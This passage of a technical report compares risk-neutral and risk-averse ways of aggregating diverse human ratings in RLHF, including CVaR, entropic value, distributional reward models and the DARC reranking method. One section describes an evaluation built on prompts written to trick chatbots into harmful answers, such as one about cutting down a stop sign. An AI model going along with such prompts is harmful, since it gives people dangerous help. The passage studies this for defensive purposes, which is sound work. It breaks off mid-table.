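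Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the argument with an example of two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is *a* if she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is defined the same way.

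The premises are that individual and moral evaluations both follow expected utility theory, and that one prospect is at least as good as another if it is at least as good for everyone (ex-ante Pareto). For example, suppose that on one coin flip, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry if it lands heads, and both get coconuts if it lands tails. On another flip, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut if it lands heads, and Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry if it lands tails. Each person has the same chance of getting each fruit on both flips, so by ex-ante Pareto the flips are equally good.

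Let the moral value of two coconuts be 0. The first flip is then worth half of x, the value of serving both people, and the second is worth half the value of serving only Ann plus half the value of serving only Bob. It follows that x is the sum of those two values. Each is the person's own utility multiplied by a weight, so

x = a · (Ann's weight) + s · (Bob's weight)

Suppose a system answers many prompts, each with a choice like the one between A and B, and chance decides which two of the ten readers are the critics each time. If ratings are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, every reader can expect 7.4 from a system that always gives A and 7.0 from one that always gives B. CVaR at 0.5, applied prompt by prompt, picks B every time and so makes everyone worse off in expectation. I see no easy way to avoid this when the critics really do change from prompt to prompt.

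If the same two people are the critics every time, ex-ante Pareto no longer determines the choice, because those two prefer B. The sum is still higher for A when everyone has equal weight. But Mongin (1994) states the theorem's conclusion as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, which does not require the weights aᵢ to be equal. B would have the higher sum if each critic's weight were more than four-thirds of everyone else's.

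The theorem's relevance is also disputed. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's results had little bearing on social ethics. One version of the objection is that the utilities come from preferences between gambles, so they may not measure how well off anyone is. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the connection to utilitarianism by adding the assumption that the utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes extends to gambles in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. In an earlier article, Mongin claims to answer at least one of Sen's main objections but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

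This worry matters in practice for ratings. A 7 is three-quarters of the way from 1 to 9, but if a 1 has utility 0 and a 9 has utility 1, a reader who prefers a certain 7 to an 80% chance of a 9 and a 20% chance of a 1 gives the 7 a utility above 0.8. If all ten readers are like that, adding up their utilities favours B without any further risk aversion in the objective. The exponential utility behind the entropic value gives a 7 a utility of 0.8 when λ is about 0.070, which is why the choice switches there. The entropic objective is therefore compatible with Harsanyi's theorem if λ describes the readers' own attitude to risk. CVaR isn't compatible in this way, because the weight it gives a person depends on how the others rate the response.

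The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue against adding an equality term to an AI system's objective, on the grounds that intuitions about how to distribute good things needn't carry over to utility. That is a fair warning against applying CVaR to true utilities, but a weaker argument against correcting raw ratings.

### Rawls and the priority view

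John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be. Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953, but he gave each person an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would maximize average utility. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would have no grounds for assigning these probabilities. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, because their whole lives were at stake and they had no second chance. Applied to ratings, Rawls's rule is equivalent to maximizing CVaR as α approaches 0.

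The standard objection to maximising the minimum rating is that it can greatly lower the average. If one reader in a million rates a response 1 and the rest rate it 9, the rule selects a response that everyone rates 2 instead, which lowers the average by about 7 points. Rawls gives little support for using the rule this way. His principle concerns the basic institutions of a society and goods such as income and opportunity, and he later wrote that it was not meant for small-scale decisions. His concern applies more closely to two readers who are served badly on every prompt than to two who dislike one answer.

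Some welfare functions fall between maximizing total utility and considering only the worst-off. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a rule for two people that protects the worse-off person while their utilities are close and switches to the sum when the gap exceeds a set limit. In *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), a single parameter controls how much each group counts. At zero, groups count by their share of the population, and as the parameter grows without limit, only the worst-off group counts.

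The priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in the 1990s, gives a different reason for extra weight. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off others are. A priority view can be written as a sum of g(uᵢ), where g rises more and more slowly. The power mean ranks responses this way. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) lists the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours more equal distributions when all else is equal, as a property of the power mean family.

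A priority view can rank options against the preference of the only person affected, even when no one else benefits. Suppose a reader's ratings are exactly their utilities, and they face an 80% chance of a 9 and a 20% chance of a 1. They prefer this gamble, which has an expected utility of 7.4, to a certain 7. A priority view that averages the square roots of utilities gives the gamble 2.6 and the certain 7 about 2.65, so it ranks the certain 7 higher.

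Defenders of the priority view can give up ex-ante Pareto for gambles and keep it for certain outcomes, an option that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list among the objections to Harsanyi's premises. This has some appeal with ten readers, because the designer knows that two of them will end up with a 1, even if nobody yet knows which two. Those two would object if they could be identified in advance. The option has less appeal with a single reader, who may be willing to take the risk.

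### Whether ratings can be compared between people

All these arguments need some way to compare one person's ratings with another's. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), an economic study of equity, states that utilities are subjective and generally unobservable, and that equality of utility is well defined only if utilities can be compared between people. The average needs less of this comparison than CVaR does.

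Averaging people's scores requires only that a one-point difference mean the same thing for everyone. It doesn't require knowing whether one person's 7 is as good as another's 7. Mongin (2010) calls a condition of this kind "Cardinality and Unit Comparability", which permits comparisons of gains and losses between people.

CVaR does depend on how people's score levels compare, because calculating it requires identifying who is worst off. Suppose A's two critics are harsh raters, and a fair conversion would add 3 to every score they give. A then has eight 9s and two 4s, and B has eight 7s and two 10s. Both averages rise by 0.6, so A still leads by 0.4. But CVaR at 0.5 is now 7 for both responses, and any larger correction would put A ahead. The entropic value also depends on these levels, because it gives more weight to people with lower scores.

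A developer could subtract each rater's own average before applying CVaR. This corrects for harsh raters, but it also removes the evidence that someone finds every available response bad. Comparisons between responses don't solve the problem, because they don't reveal each person's zero point. The average can also mislead if raters' units differ. If one of the critics' points is worth more than four-thirds of anyone else's, B has the higher total.

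### People whom the choice does not affect

If we add ten raters who give both A and B a 1, their ratings fill the lowest half, and CVaR at 0.5 becomes 1 for both responses. The new raters are indifferent between A and B, but adding them means that the preference of the two people who favored B no longer affects CVaR. A still has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0, and B still has the higher entropic value at λ = 0.5, 2.29 against 2.00.

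Adding raters who are equally satisfied with both responses can reverse the choice as well as create a tie. If the ten newcomers give both responses a 10 instead, the original ten raters make up the lowest half. CVaR at 0.5 is then 7.4 for A and 7.0 for B, so the choice switches to A even though none of the original raters changed their scores.

*Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), a study of how to spread information fairly through a network, includes "independence of unconcerned individuals" among the standard principles of welfare theory. Under this principle, people whose utility is the same whichever option is chosen should not affect the choice. Welfare functions that satisfy this and three other principles, including monotonicity and symmetry, take the form of a sum over people. The average satisfies the independence principle, as do the rankings from the entropic value and the power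 mean, but CVaR does not.

A supporter of CVaR could answer that the tie is correct because, if half the readers are at 1 with either response, finding a response that helps them is more urgent than choosing between A and B. This view is reasonable when a better response might exist, but it gives no guidance when A and B are the only options.

Breaking ties by the average selects A, so it doesn't restore the original choice of B. Leaving out the unaffected raters does restore it, but who is unaffected depends on the list of candidates. Adding a third response that raised the ten bystanders' rating from 1 to 2 would bring them back into the calculation and make A and B tie again. Rating each response by how far it falls short of each person's favourite doesn't help either, because comparing the worst half of those shortfalls selects B with the original ten raters but A once the ten bystanders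 join.

The entropic value still ranks B above A, but including the bystanders reduces the margin from 2.92 to 0.29. With β = 0.4 and equal starting probabilities, training would make B about twice as likely as A, compared with about 1,500 times as likely without the bystanders.

### Exaggeration and vetoes

An objective that gives the most weight to low ratings also gives raters an incentive to report them. Suppose most raters give response E a 9, and everyone gives the alternative, B, a 7. A minority's honest rating of E is 6, so they prefer B. They can try to block E by rating it 1 instead. The table shows how large the minority must be for this to work.

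| Objective | Share needed with honest 6s | Share needed with exaggerated 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 67% | 25% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 33% | 12.5% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Entropic value, λ = 0.5 | 49% | 3.2% |
| Median | 50% | 50% |

Under CVaR, the share of raters needed to block E shrinks in proportion to α, and as α approaches 0 a single rater can block it. The entropic value at 0.5 is the most sensitive to exaggeration here. Lying cuts the required share by a factor of about 15, compared with 2.7 for the average and CVaR, because the exponential penalty that protects people with severe complaints also protects people who invent them.

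Raters can also manipulate averaging by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. They show that neither a method that maximises average welfare nor MaxMin-RLHF is strategyproof. For the averaging method, they construct a case in which one dishonest rater ruins the result for everyone else by claiming to care intensely about a feature nobody cares about. The damage is almost unlimited because the rater can overstate a preference much more than a ten-point scale would allow.

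In the worst case, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare with k raters. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for the other voters.

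The proposed remedy estimates each rater's reward function, takes the median of each parameter across raters, and then chooses a policy cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. Under further assumptions about the available policies, the amount a rater could gain by lying shrinks as the data grow. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the basic reason for using a median, which is that misreporting never helps a rater whose only goal is to bring the median rating closer to their true rating. This guarantee does not cover raters who care about which response wins, and a median does not protect a minority.

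The form of the feedback also limits manipulation, because a person who already picks B over A every time cannot report a stronger preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that in standard RLHF, the extra room for manipulation that comes from probabilistic choices shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule under which a group that lies can raise the probability of its favourite response to at most (1 + w)/2, where w is its share of the population. For a group of 20%, that ceiling is 60%, which still allows a great deal of influence.

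Raters may also have little reason or ability to manipulate the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* notes that the incentive may weaken when voters don't know one another's preferences or the rule that will combine them. Paid annotators often lack this knowledge, but organised users who send feedback on a public system may have it.

Lowering α can't separate honest critics from dishonest ones. In the earlier example, with any α below 0.45, the 5% who gave a score of 1 can block the response, whether it harmed them or they only wanted a different answer. Discarding outlying scores, as the HelpSteer2 team did, would remove the honest critics' scores along with the exaggerated ones.

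## Estimating the spread of ratings from human feedback

The calculations so far assumed the ten ratings of A and B were known. A developer has to estimate them, usually from a few judgements per response and often from comparisons alone. This is a problem for both objectives. The usual baseline may not even be risk-neutral, because a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't always rank responses by their average rating.

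### Borda count instead of the average

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who made it. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores a response by its average chance of beating another one:

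BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The sum covers all n responses, and a response counts as tying with itself. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any value. Under these assumptions, the best fit matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number, apart from a small regularisation term. Predicted wins rise with reward, so a response with more actual wins gets a higher reward.

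In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters a lot to the poorer customers and slightly inconveniences the rest. Suppose including it raises an answer's rating by 10 points for 20% of customers and lowers it by one point for the other 80%. The average rating rises by 1.2 points, but answers that include the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

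The same can happen with A and B. If the eight people who like A rated it 8 instead of 9, its average would be 6.6, below B's 7. But those eight would still choose A over B every time, so the reward model would still score A higher.

Borda count can disagree with majority rule. In a second example, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest at 0, 90% value option b at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values option c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the option with the higher average. But b has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of people prefer it to c. CVaR at 0.5 also favours b, with 2.6 against 2 for a. Borda count, the supposedly neutral baseline, therefore favours the cautious option here, whereas in the grant example it doesn't reflect how much a minority has at stake.

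A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows how risk-averse the baseline, standard preference learning, can be. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option a below 0.8 at a. An option at or above 0.8 is worth 2a to half the people and nothing to the other half, so its average value is still a. Standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which gives the option at 1 a score of 0.55, the same as the option at 0.45, which everyone values at 0.45. The baseline in effect deducts more than half of the average value of the option at 1, although nobody has set a risk parameter.

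Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average if people's deviations from each response's average are independent and identically distributed across responses. But in those cases CVaR and the entropic value give the same ranking as the average, so the guarantee applies where the choice between risk-averse and risk-neutral objectives makes no difference.

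In general, comparisons are not enough to determine how options rank by average value. The proof uses two options and two equally common kinds of people. Everyone values the first option at 0. In one scenario, the second option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the others, so its average is 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the others, so its average is −1. Half the people choose each option in both scenarios. A learning method that always gives the same answer for the same data must therefore produce the same ranking in both, which will be wrong in one of them no matter how many comparisons are collected.

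For the same reason, comparisons don't reveal the lower tail of the ratings. If A's two critics had rated it 6 instead of 1, they would still have preferred B, but A's CVaR at 0.5 would have been 7.8 instead of 5.8, making A the cautious choice.

### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ and assumes a normal distribution. If an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

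−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fraction is the gap between the averages relative to the combined spread, and Φ turns it into the probability that a draw from a's distribution exceeds a draw from b's. The model can explain a divided vote by a small gap or by a wide spread.

The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and predicts a probability for each. Its loss is

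−log Σ_i Σ_j p_a(i) · p_b(j) · w(i, j)

where w is 1 if value i is higher than value j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. This version can represent two separate peaks, such as A's 9s and 1s, which a normal distribution can't.

Both losses are still limited by comparison data. Doubling every μ and σ leaves the first loss unchanged, so the data do not determine the scale of the rewards. Changing the scale can change how the entropic value ranks responses, but not how CVaR ranks them. In the categorical version, only the order of the ten values affects the loss. Moving the top few further apart would fit the comparisons equally well and could change which response has the higher average or CVaR, but it would not change a ranking by quantile.

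A single pair also can't show which response divides people. An 80–20 vote for A could come from the original example, in which A polarises and everyone gives B a 7, or equally from a case in which everyone gives A a 7 and B gets eight 5s and two 9s. The model needs comparisons with other responses to distinguish these cases, because a polarising response sometimes loses to weak rivals and sometimes beats strong ones. When each response appears in only one comparison, the model has to estimate its spread from similar responses.

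Both losses treat the two utilities as independent draws, although the same person judges both responses. Suppose half the raters are lenient and would give two responses 8 and 7, while the other half are harsh and would give them 4 and 3. Everyone prefers the first response, but it gets the higher utility in only 75% of independent draws from the true distributions. To fit the unanimous vote, the model has to make the distributions narrower than they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method recovers the true distribution.

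They do offer a way to measure how much hidden context matters in a dataset:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of σ²)

The r² measure is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between responses. The rest is variation within the predicted distributions. The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. Because the prompts revealed which standard applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. With a model that predicts normal distributions, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined. With a model that predicts categorical distributions, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the conflict, since r² was lowest on the combined labels, but their values differ so much that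 r² is better for comparing datasets under one model than for stating how much people disagree. The conflict was also between two labelling instructions, partly applied by GPT-3.5, rather than between groups of people.

Predicted spread can also come from the model's low confidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a categorical reward model in which ties earn no credit, so training pushes preferred responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. The paper treats a wide distribution as a sign of low confidence, and also suggests that it can capture disagreement among annotators. A risk-averse objective that penalises both kinds of spread may reject a response merely because the training data contains few like it. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their distributions to represent only the effects of hidden context, which would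 remain even with unlimited data.

### Learning quantiles from ratings

Dorka starts from ratings instead, which do record how low a score was. To estimate the τ quantile, his reward model minimises an asymmetric loss. If the actual rating y is at or above the prediction q, the loss is τ · (y − q), and if y is below q, the loss is (1 − τ) · (q − y). At τ = 0.1, predicting too high adds nine times as much loss per point as predicting too low. For A's ten ratings, the total loss is 14.4 for a prediction of 9 and 6.4 for a prediction of 1, so 1 is better. At τ = 0.5, the losses are 8 and 32, so 9 is better.

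The model estimates 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. It does this with simple linear layers on top of a language model that stays fixed. A second network, the gating network, reads only the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count. The final quantile is a weighted average:

Q(τ) = Σ_m g_m · Q_m(τ)

where the weights g_m sum to one. The gating network learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the average of the final distribution as the reward. That step therefore trains the model to get the average right, and gives no direct check on the lower tail.

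Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture of the attribute distributions, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, with no spread on either, and the attributes have equal weight. A mixture would put half its probability on each score, so its CVaR at 0.5 would be 0.1. The formula above gives 0.5 at every quantile, so its CVaR is 0.5 and the conflict between the attributes is lost. The model can still show disagreement within an attribute if the training labels contain it. But preference datasets often keep only the majority label, and Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work.

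Learning a distribution also doesn't make a system risk-averse by itself. In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fit a distribution of preferences with an optimal-transport loss, which measures how much probability must move between ratings to match the target. They then train the policy to maximise the distribution's average, so the objective is still risk-neutral with respect to the learned distribution.

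### What four raters can show

Suppose a developer skips the reward model and asks four people to rate each response. CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of the two lowest ratings. The lowest quarter of four ratings is a single rating, so CVaR at any α up to 0.25, such as 0.1, equals the lowest rating, and one person determines the entire score.

If four raters are drawn at random from a large population with A's 80–20 split, there is a 41% chance that none of them is a critic. A then gets four 9s and scores 9 under every formula, so no risk-averse objective can protect the critics missing from the sample. With three raters, the minimum in HelpSteer2, the chance of drawing no critics is 51%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 14 raters, or 59 if critics make up 5% of the population.

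The risk-averse scores are also too high on average. The table compares A's true scores with the average result over many samples of four.

| Score | True value for A | Average estimate from four raters | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.40 | 7.40 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 5.80 | 5.92 | 0.12 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.28 | 3.28 |
| Entropic value, λ = 0.5 | 4.08 | 5.59 | 1.51 |

These plug-in estimates apply the formula to the sample as if it were the whole population. The excess follows from Jensen's inequality: for a convex function f, the average of f(X) is at least f of the average of X. In the entropic value, X is the sample's average penalty, which is correct on average, and f(X) = −(1/λ) log X is convex. So on average, the estimate is at least as high as the true value, and strictly higher if the ratings vary.

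For CVaR, the argument uses the formula that Ni and Lai give, in which CVaR is the highest value of an expression over all thresholds b. For any fixed b, a sample estimates that expression correctly on average. But the plug-in estimate chooses b after seeing the sample, and so takes whichever threshold gives the highest value there. Taking a maximum is a convex operation, so Jensen's inequality applies again:

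E[max over b of the sample value] ≥ max over b of E[the sample value] = CVaR

The bias shrinks as the sample grows. For A's entropic value, it falls to about 0.03 points with 100 raters. At α = 0.5, the bias is small even with four raters, but individual estimates are very unreliable. Each is 9, 5 or 1, depending on how many critics are in the sample, and their standard deviation is about 2.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary average.

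Picking the response with the highest estimated CVaR makes the optimism worse. Suppose the candidates are B and five responses with the same 80–20 split as A, and four new people rate each one. There is a 93% chance that at least one of the five has no critics in its sample. That response then scores 9 and beats B, although its true CVaR at 0.5 is 5.8. Selecting by CVaR at 0.5 still picks one of the five over B 68% of the time with 20 raters per response, and about 12% of the time with 100. This mistake doesn't hurt a risk-neutral designer, because the five responses have a higher true average than B. Having new raters score the winner can remove the selection bias, but the plug-in CVaR computed from their ratings still has the bias from Jensen's inequality.

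A distributional reward model can reduce these problems by pooling ratings of similar responses, but it then depends more on its assumptions about the tail. Dorka estimates 19 quantiles, the lowest at 0.05, so only two of them lie in the worst tenth of the distribution. In their test on harmful responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 0.01 quantile, which is the average minus 2.33 standard deviations in the version that assumes a normal distribution. With A's true average and standard deviation, that formula gives about 0, below the bottom of the rating scale.

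### Noise that looks like dislike

Even a large sample doesn't show why a rating is low. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets with 100-point scales for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs of similar prompts. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

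The team examined 44 of the PRISM contradictions, in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares apply to contradictions, not ratings in general, and depend on the team's judgement of each case. But they show that a very low score can come from someone who doesn't strongly dislike the response.

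If such errors are as likely to be high as low, they mostly cancel out in the ordinary average, but they lower risk-averse scores. Suppose everyone's settled rating of a response is 7.5, but the ratings they actually give have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. CVaR at 0.5 is then about 5.9, and the entropic value at λ = 0.5 is 6.5. Both are below B's steady 7, so the cautious rule picks B even though everybody likes the other response more. The random low ratings reduce that response's score just as low ratings from a group of unhappy people would.

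This reversal depends on one response being harder to rate consistently than the other. If independent errors of the same size affect every response, they lower every entropic value by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Under CVaR, equal errors can change the ranking or erase useful differences. For example, if one rating in ten is a careless 1 regardless of the response, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1 both for a response that everyone considers a 9 and for one that everyone considers a 7.

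The spread of a distribution learned from comparisons can also reflect both disagreement and error. An 80–20 vote for A over B could mean that a fifth of people prefer B, or that everyone prefers A and chooses wrongly a fifth of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both disagreement and irrational choices as hidden context, so their method isn't designed to separate them.

Ni and Lai calculate how much more wrong labels can harm learning as the objective becomes more risk-averse. In their setting, an algorithm learns from one comparison per round, and an adversary may flip up to C labels over K rounds. Their upper bound on the total CVaR lost while learning has two main terms. One comes from ordinary sampling error and is proportional to √(K/α), and the other comes from flipped labels and is proportional to C/α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the sampling term by about 4.5 and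 the flipped-label term by 20, which is the largest weight CVaR can give a single outcome when α is 0.05. The sampling term grows more slowly because the weights still average one.

The remedy is to give a comparison less weight when it involves features on which the algorithm has little data, since a false label does the most damage there. The algorithm sets the weight before receiving the label. In simulations with α = 0.2, 20 flipped labels and 6,000 rounds, this roughly halved the total loss compared with the same method without weighting. A method that assumed clean labels could lose even less, but its confidence ranges stopped containing the true reward when many labels were flipped. The theory supports caution about low values of α, though its CVaR is over the outcomes of a policy and not over raters. The theory also assumes one true reward, so that a flipped label is always an error,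 but when people really disagree, it is unclear which labels are errors.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each annotator is. They assume that each comparison has one hidden true answer, which is the first response, the second or a tie. Their algorithm alternates between inferring those answers and estimating how often each annotator reports them correctly. An annotator's reliability is their accuracy averaged over the three possible answers. Mean reliability was 0.646 in the MultiPref dataset and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so for that dataset they treat annotations that share a position in the record as one person's.

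Training then gives contested comparisons less weight. With equally reliable annotators and the paper's main setting, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of about 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88. The method also discards comparisons it infers to be ties, which make up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under simple voting. In one test, a Llama-3 model's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. This suggests that some of the disagreement was unhelpful for general quality, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well the model serves people with minority preferences.

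If A's two critics consistently prefer responses that the other eight reject, the algorithm will tend to favor the eight's choices and mark the two as unreliable. The two critics' choices would then have little effect on training, much as with HelpSteer2's filtering.

Asking people to rate the same response again avoids this problem because it compares each person's ratings with each other, not with the majority's. A critic who gives A a 1 both times is consistent, however unusual that view is. With two ratings per person, half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the variance due to noise, if people's views haven't changed and the errors are independent. Subtracting this from the total variance gives an estimate of real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating only a small subset of items could keep the cost manageable.

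Repeated ratings can still mislead, because two people may each be consistent while answering different questions, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Removing inconsistent people can also shift the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that gap may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

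## Experiments that choose among existing options

Once a developer has estimated the spread of ratings, the easiest way to use the estimate is to choose among existing responses, which doesn't require retraining the policy. This also allows a fairly clean comparison of risk-neutral and risk-averse rules, because the developer can apply both to the same list of responses.

### Low quantiles and harmful responses

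Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They used prompts that other researchers had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. For 187 of these prompts, either ChatGPT or Claude had given a safe response and the other had given a harmful one. A reward model fails on such a pair if it scores the harmful response higher. To check that a model was still useful, they also measured how often it gave the higher score to the response that human annotators had judged more helpful.

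| Training labels | Reward model | Scored by | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
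| Both | Categorical | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness labels almost never preferred a harmful response, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both kinds of label restored most of the helpfulness, but the resulting model preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. The two distributional models, fitted as described in the previous section, did better when they scored responses by the 0.01 quantile instead of the average.

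One of the prompts, which asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, shows why. The harmful response is more helpful than a refusal, so its predicted average score is higher. But one labelling standard raises its score and the other lowers it, which makes its predicted distribution wider, and the refusal scores higher at the 0.01 quantile.

Part of the improvement only makes up for a worse starting point, because both distributional models failed more often than the standard model when scored by their averages. When scored by a low quantile, the categorical model failed on 25 of 187 pairs and the mean-and-variance model on 38, compared with 47 for the standard model. The nine-pair difference between the mean-and-variance and standard models could be chance if they also disagreed on many other pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that risk aversion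 doesn't hurt performance on ordinary prompts. That holds for the categorical model, but the mean-and-variance model lost 2 points of helpfulness accuracy, and both ended about 2 points below the standard model.

The hidden disagreement in this data was between two labelling instructions rather than between groups of people. The GPT-3.5 labels were also imperfect, matching human labels only 63% of the time under the same standard. Each standard supplied about half of the labels, so the test can't show whether a 0.01 quantile would protect a group of 1%, as it could in principle. The researchers only scored finished responses, and a policy trained against the same quantile might find harmful responses that score well on it. The reward models were built on Llama 2, a small model from 2023, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

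### How DARC selects a response

Zou and colleagues evaluated their selection method, DARC, in more detail and included human ratings. For each prompt, a language model writes a fixed pool of candidate responses, and every reranking rule picks from that pool. The automated tests used 16 candidates per prompt. To measure human disagreement, the team used pools of five and collected five ratings of each candidate on a scale from 0 to 10.

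The design uses one group of human raters to select a response and another to evaluate it, so a response can't look good merely because the people who chose it happened to be generous. If this split applies to the five ratings per candidate, at most four are available for selection, which leaves a high chance of missing a small group of critics.

DARC has three main variants. The settings below are the defaults, written in this report's notation.

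- The entropic rule picks the candidate with the highest entropic value, at λ = 1.
- The capped rule, DARC-τ, first removes candidates whose risk premium is above a limit. The limit is the 25th percentile of the premiums in the pool, so about four of 16 candidates remain.
- The tie-breaking rule, DARC-ε, keeps every candidate whose entropic value is within 0.25 of the best, then picks the one with the smallest standard deviation.

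Because the cap is relative, it keeps the least contentious quarter of the pool even if every candidate is contentious, and it removes the other three-quarters even if everyone nearly agrees on all of them. Zou and colleagues describe the rule's last step inconsistently. In the main text, the rule picks the remaining candidate with the highest entropic value, but in the list of settings it picks the one with the highest average.

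Tie-breaking can reject a response that everyone likes at least as much as the one chosen. As before, nine people rate response C at 7 and one rates it at 9, while everyone rates response B at 7. At λ = 1, the entropic value is 7.09 for C and 7 for B. Because this gap is below 0.25, the rule picks B for its lower standard deviation, whereas choosing by entropic value alone would have selected C.

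The main baseline is Best-of-K, which picks the candidate with the highest estimated average. Zou and colleagues also compare DARC with five other methods that need no retraining of the policy:

- Best-of-Poisson looks at a random subset of the pool and picks the highest average there, so it optimises the score less aggressively.
- Caution subtracts a penalty from responses that a second model considers atypical.
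- MC-Dropout scores each response several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, then subtracts the standard deviation of those scores from their average.
- RBoN gives extra credit to responses that the language model considers likely.
- DeAL uses the reward model to steer the text as it is written, so it doesn't pick from the shared pool.

An appendix also defines a rule that picks the option with the highest CVaR, but the main results don't include it, so they can't show whether the entropic value works better than CVaR.

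### What the human raters reported

The tie-breaking rule did best among these methods. Compared with Best-of-K, it raised the average human score from 7.56 to 8.08 and lowered the standard deviation between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. The table also gives results for a high-disagreement subset, the 20% of prompts on which opinions differed most.

| Method | Average, all prompts | Rater deviation, all prompts | Average, high disagreement | Rater deviation, high disagreement |
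|---|---|---|---|---|
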